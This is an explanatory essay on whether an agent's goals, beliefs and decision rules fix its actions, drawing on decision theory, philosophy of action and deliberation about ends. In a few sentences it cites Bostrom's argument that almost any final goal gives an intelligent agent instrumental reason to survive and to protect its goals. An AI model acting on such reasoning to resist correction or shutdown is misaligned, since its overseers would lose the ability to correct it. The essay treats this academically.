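# Do an agent's final goals or utility function determine what it does?

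## What it would mean for a goal to determine an action

People usually explain an action by naming what the person wanted. For example, a student spends Saturday in the library because she wants to pass an exam. Decision theorists, who study how agents choose or ought to choose, make this kind of explanation mathematical by writing an agent's wants as numbers and looking for the act that scores best. (An agent is anything, usually a person, that can deliberate and act.) Both approaches suggest that what an agent ultimately wants determines what it does, so someone who knew the goal well enough could work out the action.

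According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the standard view is that beliefs and desires or values completely determine what an agent chooses on any given occasion, though this is "not uncontroversial". The controversy is partly over the word "determine", which people use for several different relations between a goal and an act, and partly over agents themselves. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that we can partly predict what even a vastly intelligent machine would do by asking what its final goals are, or what almost any final goal would give it reason to do. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, rejects such predictions because, he argues, nobody can write down a complete utility function for an agent in an open environment.

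### The terms

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to reach another goal. A man who saves money to visit his daughter wants the money instrumentally, and may want the visit for its own sake. The same thing can be either kind of goal. Most people seem to value their own survival for its own sake, but as Bostrom points out, an agent that does not would often still have an instrumental reason to survive, since it could then keep working towards its final goals.

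The simplest goals are either achieved or not. The textbook chapter *Agent Design Space* gives the example of getting coffee for someone called Sam. Such a goal divides outcomes into successes and failures but doesn't rank the outcomes within either group, so coffee that arrives in an hour satisfies it as well as coffee that arrives now.

A utility function is more detailed than a goal. It gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Suppose someone would rather holiday in Cardiff than in Bangkok, and in Bangkok than in Amsterdam. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that order, and so do 100, 2 and 1. To measure how much she prefers one city to another, we can ask her to compare a certain trip to Bangkok with a lottery whose prizes are Cardiff and Amsterdam. We ask what chance of Cardiff would make the two options equally good to her. If she says three quarters,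 Bangkok is at 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. Frank Ramsey proposed this method in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern later built a theory of utility on it.

Beliefs are about how things are, and they come in degrees, so a person may be 60% confident that it will rain. Beliefs differ from wants in what happens when the world doesn't match them. Someone who believes the baker is open drops that belief when she finds the door locked, but she still wants bread. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024) draw a similar contrast between beliefs and intentions in *Practical Reason*. A person who intends to go shopping on Wednesday does not give up the intention when she notices that she has not gone yet. She goes, making the world match her intention.

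A decision rule is the procedure that takes an agent from utilities and beliefs to a choice. The best-known rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities the act may lead to, each weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Taking it means a dry but encumbered walk, worth 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it means a soaking, worth 0, if it rains and a dry walk with free hands, worth 10, if it doesn't. Taking the umbrella therefore has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, she ranks the outcomes in the same order, but taking the umbrella scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4,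 so she should leave it. Even when an agent's beliefs are known, then, her ranking of the outcomes is not enough to settle which act the rule selects, because the choice also depends on how far apart the utilities are.

A policy specifies what an agent does in every situation it may meet. A woman who carries an umbrella whenever the sky is grey, and never otherwise, has a policy for umbrellas even if she has never put it into words. Together, the policy and the situation determine the action, unless the policy leaves something to chance. We can therefore make the question of whether goals determine actions more precise by asking how many of an agent's possible policies a given goal rules out.

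### A courier at a river

A courier has to deliver a parcel across a river, and she only wants to arrive soon. She can take the bridge, which takes 10 minutes if it is open and 60 if it is closed and she has to turn back, or the road, which always takes 30. She has to choose before she knows whether the bridge is open.

Let *p* be the probability she assigns to the bridge being open. Her expected time by the bridge is then 10*p* + 60(1 − *p*) = 60 − 50*p* minutes, which is less than 30 only if *p* is greater than 0.6. If each minute of delay matters equally to her, her utility is the negative of her travel time in minutes, so she maximizes expected utility by taking the route with the shorter expected time.

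| Chance that the bridge is open | Expected minutes by bridge | Minutes by road | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 25 | 30 | Bridge |
| 0.6 | 30 | 30 | Either |
| 0.5 | 35 | 30 | Road |

Her utility function is the same in every row, but she takes the bridge at 0.7 and the road at 0.5. A dispatcher who knew her goal perfectly but knew nothing of her beliefs could not tell which way she would go. At 0.6, knowing her beliefs as well would not be enough, because the rule permits either route. If she takes the road, something other than her goal, her belief and the rule must explain why, perhaps habit or a coin toss. Her policy therefore includes a choice that her utility function does not determine.

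The words "wants to arrive soon" also leave her utility function partly open. Imagine a second courier, whose parcel spoils after 45 minutes. She too prefers 10 minutes to 30 and 30 to 60, but for her the gap between 30 and 60 is enormous. On a scale from 0 to 1 she might put 10 minutes at 1, 30 minutes at 0.9 and 60 minutes at 0. At *p* = 0.7 the bridge is worth 0.7 to her and the road 0.9, so she takes the road where the first courier takes the bridge. She would need to be more than 90% sure of the bridge before she tried it. (The break-even chance is the holiday lottery over again: it measures how good a certain 30 minutes is, compared with the best and the worst that can happen.)

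A utility function also needs a decision rule to determine an action. A very cautious courier might compare only the worst outcome of each route, 60 minutes by the bridge and 30 by the road, and take the road unless she was certain that the bridge was open. A decision rule could even minimize utility. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a score for how unlikely it is that a policy's performance on some utility function is an accident. A policy that does as badly as possible on the function can score as high as one that does as well as possible, because doing so badly is no accident either. Some readers may feel that such a policy is directed *against* the goal, and the paper mentions a change of sign that would register this.

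### Four senses of "determine"

A goal may *fix* an act, in the sense that together with other facts it leaves only one option. If the courier puts the chance at 0.7 and follows the rule of highest expected utility, her goal fixes her choice of the bridge in this sense. This is not fatalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* defines as the thesis that events will happen no matter what we do, because she would have taken the road had she been less sure of the bridge. The same entry distinguishes determinism from predictability. The courier's goal, belief and rule may leave her only one route even though the dispatcher, who doesn't know what she is thinking, can't tell which. Near the threshold, a rough knowledge of her belief would not help him much, since she takes the road at 0.59 and the bridge at 0.61.

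A goal may also *cause* an act, in the sense that wanting the thing is part of what brings the act about. The belief-desire theory, the standard theory in contemporary philosophy of action, understands goals this way. A goal can fix an act without causing it. Suppose the courier is 70% confident of the bridge but is daydreaming when she sets out, and simply follows a colleague's bicycle across it. Her goal, belief and rule singled out the bridge, but they did not cause her to cross it. A goal can also cause an act without fixing it. If she is only 60% confident, her wish to arrive soon still gets her onto her bicycle and out of the yard, but it does not settle which route she takes. Some philosophers deny that goals are causes at all. On their accounts, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes as widely rejected, naming a person's goal makes her action intelligible,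 and this does not require any inner state that caused it.

An observer can *predict* an act from a goal even when the goal neither fixes nor causes the details. The dispatcher can be fairly confident that the courier will reach the customer within the hour and will not go home instead, although he cannot name her route. Bostrom's first ground for prediction is similarly coarse. If designers manage to build an agent that stably pursues a certain goal, one can predict that it will pursue that goal. Prediction can also work without a true account of the mechanism. Economists sometimes use expected utility theory to predict people's choices, whether or not anyone calculates in the way it describes, although its predictions are wrong in many real-life situations. Daniel Dennett's intentional stance similarly treats a system as having beliefs and desires because this helps to predict what it will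 do.

Finally, a goal may merely *describe* an act once it is over. Suppose that the courier, at 0.7, takes the road after all. An onlooker can say that she must have valued a quiet ride, but if she had taken the bridge, he would have said that she valued speed. Any agent can be described as maximising utility if we assign 1 to whatever it did and 0 to everything else. *The Possible Incommensurability of Utilities and the Learning of Goals* objects that this is circular, since a utility function is meant to explain and predict the choice, and here the choice is used to explain the utility function. The objection applies when the function covers only the choice it was derived from. If the onlooker infers from fifty past deliveries that the courier likes quiet roads, his description also predicts the fifty-first delivery and could be wrong about it.

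Whether describing an agent's preferences also explains its actions depends partly on what a preference is. According to the "revealed preference" theory, which is popular among economists, preferences just represent a person's choices or dispositions to choose. Most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgement that one option is better or more desirable than another, and they expect it to explain the choice. In their view, a person can make a choice without having a preference that led her to make it.

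### Three grounds for doubt

The courier example favors the view that goals determine actions, because she has only one goal, two routes and a single unknown. Doubts about the view arise when any of these simplifications is removed.

Conditions change. From the top of the hill the courier may see a line of lorries waiting at the bridge. That case is easy to handle, because her estimate of *p* falls and she turns off. It is less clear what her goal implies if she finds the river in flood, an injured cyclist at the roadside, or a note from the customer asking her to come tomorrow. Heylighen holds that no list of outcomes could be long enough. Drawing on the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, he argues that achieving a goal in the real world means keeping many interacting variables within acceptable limits, and that these variables have more combinations than any physical computer could map and evaluate.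 His argument concerns what anyone can write down or compute, so it doesn't settle whether an agent might have a goal that covers cases nobody has listed. The goal may change too. Bostrom thinks that agents generally have reason to protect their final goals, but he allows for exceptions, such as an agent that adopts keeping its promises as a new final goal so that others will trust it. He adds that people often seem content to let their final goals drift, perhaps because they do not know precisely what they are. Someone who believes that goals fix actions can answer that new circumstances change only the agent's beliefs, while its utility function stays the same. The dispute is then over whether every change can be explained that way.

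An agent's values can also conflict. The courier cares only about time, but a doctor has to weigh a patient's suffering against life expectancy, and both against cost. A shopper may want her purchase to be safe, elegant, cheap and sustainably made, and Heylighen asks how she is supposed to combine these. If sustainability matters more to her than safety, does it matter three times as much, or one and a half times? Perhaps the values do not add up and instead interact in some more complicated way. A utility function has to specify how they combine, and there may be no right answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an ascetic monk and a happy libertine. It may be impossible to say whose life contains more good, but assigning utilities forces the comparison. When a person neither ranks one of two options above the other nor counts them as equally good, her preferences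 are incomplete. Many philosophers see nothing irrational in that. Most decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, ask only that it be *possible* to complete the preferences without breaking the other rules of rationality. But there may be several ways to complete them, and which act is best may depend on which way is used.

The third doubt concerns timing. Some philosophers think that when someone is deliberating, what she will do is open until she does it. Wallace and Kiesewetter describe a person who judges that she should go back to work on a conference paper but reads a mystery novel for another hour. On the view of practical reasoning they call narrow, reasoning ends with the judgement about what one ought to do, and what one *will* do is settled in some other way. On broader views, reasoning ends in an intention or in the action itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts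 the standard theory with a more radical position, that an agent can begin an action for no reason and without any prior intention. Those who hold this position grant that reasons may influence an agent strongly, even decisively, but deny that acting consists only in being moved by reasons. Defenders of the standard theory answer that beginning an action consists in its being caused by the agent's own desires, beliefs or intentions. Both sides can accept that at 0.6 the courier's wish to arrive soon leaves her two routes. They disagree about whether something else about her has already ruled one out before she turns the handlebars.

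## The view that goals and beliefs together fix the action

On the more serious version of the view, an agent's goals and beliefs together determine what it does. Few people would say that a goal is enough by itself, since the courier had the same goal when she took the bridge at 0.7 and the road at 0.5. Philosophers of action have tried to explain how a want and a belief bring about an action, and decision theorists have tried to calculate which action a given set of wants and beliefs selects. Anyone who holds the view needs both accounts, because a calculation can identify the right act without explaining why the agent performed it, as with the daydreaming courier.

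### Wants and beliefs as causes

The Scottish philosopher David Hume held in the eighteenth century that belief alone never moves anyone to act. Someone who knows that the bakery is open won't go there unless she wants bread or something else the trip would bring her. Anti-Humeans reply that a belief about what would be good can sometimes move a person to act without any desire. Both views hold that the action comes from the agent's own attitudes.

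Donald Davidson gave the belief-desire theory its modern form in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). He argues that whenever someone acts for a reason, she has a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind and believes that her action is of that kind. He calls this pair the primary reason for the action. The favourable attitude may be a lifelong love of children, a moral principle or a passing whim. It need not include a judgement that the action is worth doing. A man may have an urge all his life to drink a can of paint and never think, even as he gives in, that it is a good idea.

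Davidson then claims that the primary reason causes the action. Suppose that a man wants to lose weight, thinks that exercise would help, and exercises. He might still have exercised only to please his doctor. Davidson argues that rival accounts don't explain the difference between "he exercised *and* he wanted to lose weight" and "he exercised *because* he wanted to lose weight". His opponents, many of whom followed Wittgenstein, said that a reason explains an action by placing it in a familiar pattern, as when we learn that a driver who raised his arm was signalling a turn. But a driver may know that he ought to signal, know how to do it, and raise his arm at the right moment for some other reason. His action fits the pattern, but we don't know why he raised his arm unless we also know which reason caused the movement. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, Davidson was mainly responsible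 for making the causal view dominant again, at a time when many of his contemporaries were convinced that reasons could not be causes.

The theory supports determination less than it may seem to. Davidson denies that we can sharpen our generalizations about reasons and actions into laws that reliably predict what people do. He is certain that a rock broke the window, because he saw it happen, but he knows no law for predicting which blows will break which windows. Some law must cover the event, but it may use quite different concepts. Similarly, the law that covers a desire and the action it causes may be neurological or chemical and may not mention desires. So even if a law fixes the courier's act, it need not describe the cause as "wanting to arrive soon". Her desire also leaves the details of the act open. She crosses the bridge at a precise moment and in a particular way, but any number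 of crossings would have satisfied her.

A desire and a belief can also cause the act they give a reason for without the agent doing it intentionally. Suppose the courier is still hesitating, and the thought of arriving early excites her so much that her hands shake and the bicycle swerves onto the bridge. Her desire and belief caused the crossing, but she did not cross intentionally. Defenders of the causal theory therefore require that attitudes cause the action "in the right way", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the difficulty of specifying that way the theory's most serious problem. Many philosophers of action now also include intentions, which they hold do not reduce to desires and beliefs. Davidson himself came to think he had been wrong to expect intending to be simple.

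Weakness of will raises a different difficulty. In a 1969 essay, Davidson describes an agent who intentionally does one thing while judging that, all things considered, another available action would be better. If reasons are causes, we would expect the best reason to be the strongest cause. Davidson answers that the reason with the most causal force need not be the one the agent thinks best. This saves the causal theory, but it means that an observer who knew exactly which action was best given an agent's goals and beliefs could still be wrong about what she would do.

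### Weighing wants against each other

A primary reason shows what spoke for an action. It doesn't show how much spoke against it, and Davidson says that any serious theory for predicting actions must find a way to evaluate the relative force of competing desires and beliefs. Expected utility theory offers one. Write *P*(*s*) for the probability that the agent gives to a state of the world *s*, and *u*(*a*, *s*) for the utility of what happens if she does *a* in that state. Then

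EU(*a*) = *P*(*s*₁) × *u*(*a*, *s*₁) + *P*(*s*₂) × *u*(*a*, *s*₂) + …

with one term for each state.

Suppose that the courier also hates paying tolls, and that the approach to the bridge has a toll, which she pays whether or not the bridge is open. She minds it as much as eight minutes of delay. At a 0.7 chance that the bridge is open, taking it now has an expected utility of 0.7 × (−18) + 0.3 × (−68) = −33, against −30 for the road, so she takes the road. She would take the bridge only if she were more than 76% confident that it was open. Her wish for speed conflicts with her dislike of tolls, and the theory resolves the conflict by using a rate of exchange between them. Anyone who claims that her goals fix her choice must therefore assume that such a rate exists.

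### What the representation theorems prove

Decision theorists can prove, rather than assume, that such numbers exist if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known proof in 1944. It sets four conditions, called axioms, on preferences between lotteries, which are options that yield various prizes with known probabilities.

*Completeness* requires the agent to rank any two lotteries or be indifferent between them. *Transitivity* requires that if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A. *Continuity* requires that if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to her as B. Continuity made the holiday lottery possible. Some people reject it because they would accept no chance of death, however small, to gain ten dollars.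 But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar note they had dropped, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

*Independence* requires that if she likes B at least as much as A, this does not change when we mix each with the same third prize in the same proportion. Many people violate this seemingly harmless condition in a case that the French economist Maurice Allais introduced in the early 1950s. Someone will draw one of a hundred tickets, and the lotteries pay as follows.

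| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1 because they don't want to risk ending up with nothing when they could have had $2,400 for certain. Many of the same people prefer L3 to L4 because they may well win nothing either way and L3 has the bigger prize. No utilities for the amounts of money fit both preferences. L1 and L2 pay the same on tickets 35–100, so those tickets cancel out, and preferring L2 means that 0.34 × *u*($2,400) is greater than 0.01 × *u*($0) + 0.33 × *u*($2,500). L3 and L4 also pay the same on those tickets, and preferring L3 means that 0.34 × *u*($2,400) is *smaller* than that same sum.

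One response is to describe the outcomes more finely, so that winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 counts as worse than just winning nothing. This restores consistency, but anyone free to redescribe outcomes this way can make any choices look consistent. The philosopher Lara Buchak instead keeps the original outcomes and changes the decision rule, adding a function for how willing the agent is to accept a risk of something bad for a chance of something good.

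Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for its zero and unit, which are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale.

In most choices the chances are unknown, and the courier has to rely on her own estimate of whether the bridge is open. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a theorem for cases like hers. His axioms concern preferences among acts, which he treats as functions from states of the world to outcomes. For example, going for a walk without an umbrella leads to a miserable stroll if it rains and a comfortable one if it doesn't.

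| Savage's axiom | In plain words |
|---|---|
| Ordering | Preferences among acts are complete and transitive. |
| Sure Thing Principle | In comparing two acts, ignore any state in which both have the same outcome. |
| State neutrality | Learning which state is actual does not change how she ranks the outcomes. |
| Same bets for any prize | If she would rather stake one prize on rain than on snow, she would rather stake any other prize on rain too. |
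| Non-triviality | She prefers some act to some other. |
| Non-atomicity | If she prefers one act to another, adding a terrible or wonderful outcome to either leaves the preference in place, provided that its chance is small enough. |

Savage showed that if someone's preferences satisfy these axioms, there is exactly one probability function and, apart from the choice of zero and unit, exactly one utility function such that she prefers whichever act has the higher expected utility. Preferences can therefore reveal beliefs. For example, if she would rather win a prize on heads than the same prize on tails, and doesn't care how the coin lands for its own sake, she presumably thinks heads is more likely.

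The theorem requires an act for every way of assigning outcomes to states. Nobody could choose to perform some of these acts, such as one that yields a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. Describing outcomes in more detail makes the problem worse. How good lemonade is depends on the weather, so state neutrality requires an outcome such as "I drink lemonade in hot weather", and the theorem then requires an act that has this outcome when it is cold.

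### A money pump

The theorems apply to preferences that obey the axioms. Decision theorists who think that preferences *should* obey them often point to what happens to people whose preferences do not. Take someone who prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple, an example from AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021). No utility function fits these preferences, since the apple would need a higher number than the pear, the pear than the quince, and the quince than the apple. Suppose that she will pay one coin to swap a fruit for one she prefers, and that she starts with an apple and ten coins.

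| Trade | Fruit afterwards | Coins afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Apple | 10 |
| Apple for quince | Quince | 9 |
| Quince for pear | Pear | 8 |
| Pear for apple | Apple | 7 |

She made every trade because she preferred what she was getting, yet she now holds the apple she started with and has three fewer coins. After three rounds she will have one coin left.

The argument assumes that she takes each offer as it comes. Suppose instead that she knows the three offers in advance, and that refusing one ends the trading. Working backwards, she sees that if she accepts the pear she will go on to pay for the apple, and she prefers the quince she would already have. So she buys the quince for one coin and stops. Here her cyclic preferences don't lead to any loss she minds, although an exploiter who can go on making offers may do better. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has discussed and revised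 the argument in recent work.

Even where the loss is real, an agent that could suffer it won't necessarily change its preferences. According to AI Impacts, the agent would have to detect the cycle among its preferences, face a large enough chance of loss to care about, treat the loss as a reason to change, and be able to alter its own preferences. Someone who meets no traders may keep her cyclic preferences for life. The money pump is therefore a reason to have transitive preferences, but at most a weak reason to predict that a particular agent has them. Because expected utility theory often fails to describe people's behavior, researchers have proposed several models to replace it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* surveys some of them.

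### From a representation to a cause

If someone's preferences satisfy the axioms, the theorems show that a function can represent them, but not that the function, or anything in her head that corresponds to it, produces her choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* concedes that her preferences might even have little to do with what she really believes and desires, and a different formula might match her psychology better. The same note also offers the reply that the best explanation of why her preferences fit the expected utility formula is that they come from the beliefs and desires the formula attributes to her.

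The strength of this inference depends on which other explanations are available. Imagine two couriers who take the bridge whenever they are more than 60% confident that it is open. One compares expected times, and the other follows a habit picked up from a colleague without thinking about it. As long as the road takes 30 minutes, the same utility function represents both couriers' choices. Then the council widens the road, which cuts the trip to 20 minutes. The courier who compares times now needs to be more than 80% confident to take the bridge, so at 70% confidence she switches to the road, while the one with the habit still takes the bridge. Only a change of this kind gives an observer grounds to say that a preference for short journeys causes the choices and does not just fit them.

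Decision theorists disagree about whether utility could be a cause. Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, distinguishes two readings. Formalists think that the psychological facts are facts about how the agent ranks her options, and that a utility function merely redescribes this ranking, so it would be circular to explain the ranking by the function. Realists think that the strength of a preference is a real fact about a person's mind, which her ranking helps us to measure.

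Wedgwood argues against the neo-Humean view, on which a rational choice maximizes expected utility and utility measures only how strongly the agent prefers things. He asks what kind of mental state a preference is, and finds no candidate that both obeys the axioms of expected utility theory and leaves utility a role in the theory.

A person can rationally like a man's company because he is witty and dislike it because he is callous. So if preferences are likings, a rational person's preferences need not form a single ranking.

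If preferences are choices, so that preferring B to A means counting B as eligible and A as not, then adding an option can change a person's preferences. Wedgwood considers someone choosing between a career in the army and a career in the church, which are good in such different ways that neither is better and they are not equally good. She counts both as eligible. If she is also offered the same army career with $500 more in salary, the original army career is no longer eligible, but the church still is. On this definition she now prefers the church to the original army career, although she did not before, and a fixed utility for each option cannot reproduce that change.

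The remaining possibility is that a preference is a belief that one option is better than another. Suppose an agent is 51% sure that A is better than B by one unit of value, and 49% sure that B is better than A by a hundred units. She thinks A is probably better, but she would be foolish to choose it. We can repair the definition by saying that she prefers the option with the higher *expected* goodness. Preferences then do satisfy coherence axioms such as transitivity and independence. But now, Wedgwood says, her beliefs about goodness guide the choice, and preference and utility play no role. He concludes that rational choices maximize expected "choiceworthiness", a kind of goodness, and calls this view neo-Aristotelian.

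The best answer starts from Daniel Hausman's definition of a preference as a *total* comparative evaluation, a ranking that takes in everything the agent regards as relevant. On this definition, mixed feelings about a man's company are inputs to one preference rather than two contradictory preferences. Wedgwood objects that such an evaluation seems to be just a value judgement. But a person who has considered everything she cares about may rank vanilla above chocolate without believing that vanilla is better in any sense that others ought to accept. In the case of the two careers, the neo-Humean can define preference by comparing options two at a time, then rule out any option if the agent prefers another available one. The original army career is ruled out because the agent prefers the better-paid army career. She never has to prefer the church to the original army career, so her utilities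 don't have to change when the available options do.

The drawback of this answer is that it leaves her two options where a single utility function might have left one, because her preferences between the careers are incomplete and it takes a set of utility functions to represent them. Wedgwood's theory has the same consequence, because he allows that choiceworthiness sometimes ranks options only partially. He and the neo-Humeans disagree mostly about what the numbers measure. On both views, what the agent values and what she believes narrow her options by means of an expectation, but sometimes leave more than one act open.

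### What happens when the news changes

A decision theorist can argue that goals and beliefs together fix an agent's actions even though nobody knows in advance what will happen along the way. A utility function assigns values to outcomes rather than listing future acts. Combined with a rule for changing beliefs, it yields a policy that responds to new information.

Suppose the courier sets out 70% confident that the bridge is open, and a reliable sign stands where the two routes split. When she reads that the bridge is closed, her probability that it is open falls to 0, the expected time by the bridge rises from 25 minutes to 60, and she takes the road. A prediction that she would cross the bridge would be wrong, even though her utility function has not changed. We could even have worked out before she left that she would take the road if the bridge was marked closed, by comparing her possible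 responses to the sign.

| If the sign reads "open" | If the sign reads "closed" | Expected minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | Road | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 30 = 16 |
| Bridge | Bridge | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 60 = 25 |
| Road | Road | 30 |
| Road | Bridge | 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 60 = 39 |

The policy in the top row is the best for her, and it includes both routes. The table also shows that without the sign she can do no better than 25 minutes, so she should be willing to ride up to nine minutes out of her way to read it. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved more generally that someone who maximizes expected utility will always look at free evidence that may bear on her decision.

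Evidence is often less conclusive than a sign. Under the standard rule, conditionalization, when she becomes certain of something, her new confidence in any claim should equal her old confidence in that claim given what she has learnt. Suppose lorries queue on nine days in ten when the bridge is closed and two in ten when it is open. If she sees a queue, her probability that the bridge is open should drop from 0.7 to 0.14 ÷ (0.14 + 0.27), or about 0.34, and she should take the road. If she sees no queue, the probability should rise to about 0.95.

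Davidson gives a similar picture of ordinary action without the numbers. Someone driving, or swimming a strait, has more or less fixed purposes that direct the whole activity, and a "continuing input of information" that he uses to adjust what he does. The driver's general wish to arrive safely doesn't explain why he raises his arm now and not a minute earlier. He raises it now because he has just noticed his turn.

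This reply answers the objection when the agent already assigns a probability to the news and a utility to what may follow from it. It is harder to say whether the reply also covers events she never imagined. But a change in behaviour alone is not evidence that the goal has changed, or that it did not determine the act.

### What a utility function needs before it fixes an act

The courier's policy depends on more than her utilities, and any of these other factors can change what she does while her utilities stay the same. Her beliefs are the obvious example. A false sign at the junction affects which way she goes just as it would if it were true.

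She also needs a set of options. If a ferry could take her across in 15 minutes but she has never heard of it, she won't take it. People can disagree about what counts as an option. In Homer's story, Ulysses would most like to hear the Sirens untied and then sail home. His second choice is to have the crew tie him to the mast, and his last is to stay on the island forever. If sailing past untied and then going home is one of his options, he should choose it. But he predicts that once he hears the singing he will stay. Decision theorists call someone who takes such predictions into account a *sophisticated* chooser. A sophisticated Ulysses rules out that plan and orders the crew to tie him up. A *naive* Ulysses has the same preferences but ignores such predictions, so he sails untied and never gets home.

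What an agent does also depends on its decision rule. "Maximize expected utility" can be interpreted in ways that lead to different choices, as a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb shows. A predictor who is right 99 times in 100 has put $1,000 in a clear box. She has also put $1,000,000 in a closed box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing in it if she predicted that you would take both. Evidential decision theorists use the probability of each state *given* that you perform the act. Counting a dollar as one unit of utility, the closed box alone is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and both boxes are worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so they favor taking only the closed box. Causal decision theorists use the probabilities of states that your act cannot influence. They favor taking both boxes, because the money is already in the closed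 box or it isn't, and either way you get $1,000 more by taking both. Two people with the same utilities and the same beliefs about the predictor can therefore act differently if they use different rules.

When two acts tie for first place, an agent needs some way to pick. Wedgwood suggests that she first works out which options are eligible and then, if there are several, takes one arbitrarily. Her goals and beliefs explain the first step. To predict the second, an observer would have to know something else, such as the courier's coin or habit at 0.6.

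Finally, she must be able to work out the answer in time. With one sign at the junction, she has four policies to compare. With five independent signs that can each read two ways, there are 32 combinations of news and 2³², or more than four billion, policies. She can avoid most of this work by waiting for the news and then comparing two routes, but that shortcut fails when her choice now affects her later options. Two chess players may have the same goal, see the same board and know the same rules, and still make different moves because one looks further ahead.

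## The view that final ends are too indefinite to fix an action until they are specified

Expected utility theory can select an act once an agent's values for the possible outcomes are set. The courier's values were set, because a good delivery was simply a quick one. Many of the things people want for their own sake are less definite. Someone who knows a great deal about the world may want a good life, a satisfying job or a worthwhile holiday without yet knowing what would count as one. Some philosophers conclude that deliberation, the thinking people do when deciding how to act, is partly about ends. They think an agent often has to make a vague end more definite before that end can guide a particular act, and they call this specification.

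Aristotle seems to say the opposite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* cites his claim in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that deliberation is of means. He says there that a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal. *Deliberation is of Ends* (Kolnai, 1962) reverses the claim in its title. The reversal is most plausible when the end is in doubt. A doctor whose patient has pneumonia can take healing for granted and look for the right drug. If her patient is dying, she may have to decide whether caring well for him means a few more weeks of life, less pain, or getting him home, and knowing more about drugs won't settle that question.

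### Dewey's ends-in-view

The American philosopher John Dewey attacked the idea of fixed ends in *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922). Aristotle explained an acorn's growth by the complete form towards which it develops. Scientists gave up such explanations in the seventeenth century, but Dewey complained that moral philosophers went on treating human action as movement towards an end that lies beyond it. They disagreed only about whether that end was pleasure, perfection or something else.

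Dewey starts from activity instead. People first throw and shoot without any purpose, notice the results and like some of them. They then throw to get those results, and make targets to aim at. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey’s Moral Philosophy* describes the same development in a baby, who at first cries only because she is hungry. Once she notices that crying brings food, she can cry in order to be fed. Dewey calls such an aim an "end-in-view", a consequence that someone foresees and uses to direct what she is doing now. A mariner uses the stars to direct his sailing without sailing towards them. He does sail towards the harbour, but even the harbour is a point where his activity will change direction, since he has other things to do when he gets there.

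According to Dewey, an aim usually begins as a wish, which combines dissatisfaction with how things are and a picture of something better. The wish becomes an aim only when the person works it out in terms of the available means. People envied birds, but flying was only a daydream until someone studied how a creature heavier than air stays up. Working out the means can also change the end. The encyclopedia gives the example of a woman who eats ice cream without thinking about it until she discovers that its lactose gives her stomach aches. She imagines giving it up, taking pills, or switching to a lactose-free kind, and ends up with the new aim of eating lactose-free ice cream.

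Much of Dewey's attack concerns how people *ought* to deliberate. He thinks that statesmen and captains of industry often become so absorbed in one result that they overlook everything else their actions bring about. Dewey would say that such a man deliberates badly, but an observer who knew his goal could still predict much of what he would do. Dewey also accepts that ends move people, since he thinks a foreseen consequence brings deliberation to a close and prompts the act. But he rejects the assumption that the end was complete before deliberation began.

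### Constituents and the appreciation of the situation

The British philosopher David Wiggins found room for deliberation about ends within Aristotle's own theory. *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (Wiggins 1980, first published in 1976) points out that Aristotle's phrase for what we deliberate about, things "toward the end", covers two relations. One is the relation of a cause to its effect. A cloak keeps a cold person covered and a drug relieves pain, and in both cases what the person wants is clear beforehand. The other is the relation of a constituent to the end it helps to make up. An evening with friends, for example, is part of a good holiday rather than a cause of it.

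Wiggins argues that when an end is vague, the main difficulty is finding a description of it that is both adequate and achievable. He reads Aristotle as treating this as an intellectual problem for practical wisdom, the ability to judge well about how to live. This reading also makes sense of Aristotle's remark that people's choices reveal their characters better than their actions do. A self-indulgent man and a temperate one may both say that they want to live well, but the self-indulgent man's choices show his mistaken idea of what living well is. If the two differed only in their skill at finding means, their choices would instead show which of them was cleverer.

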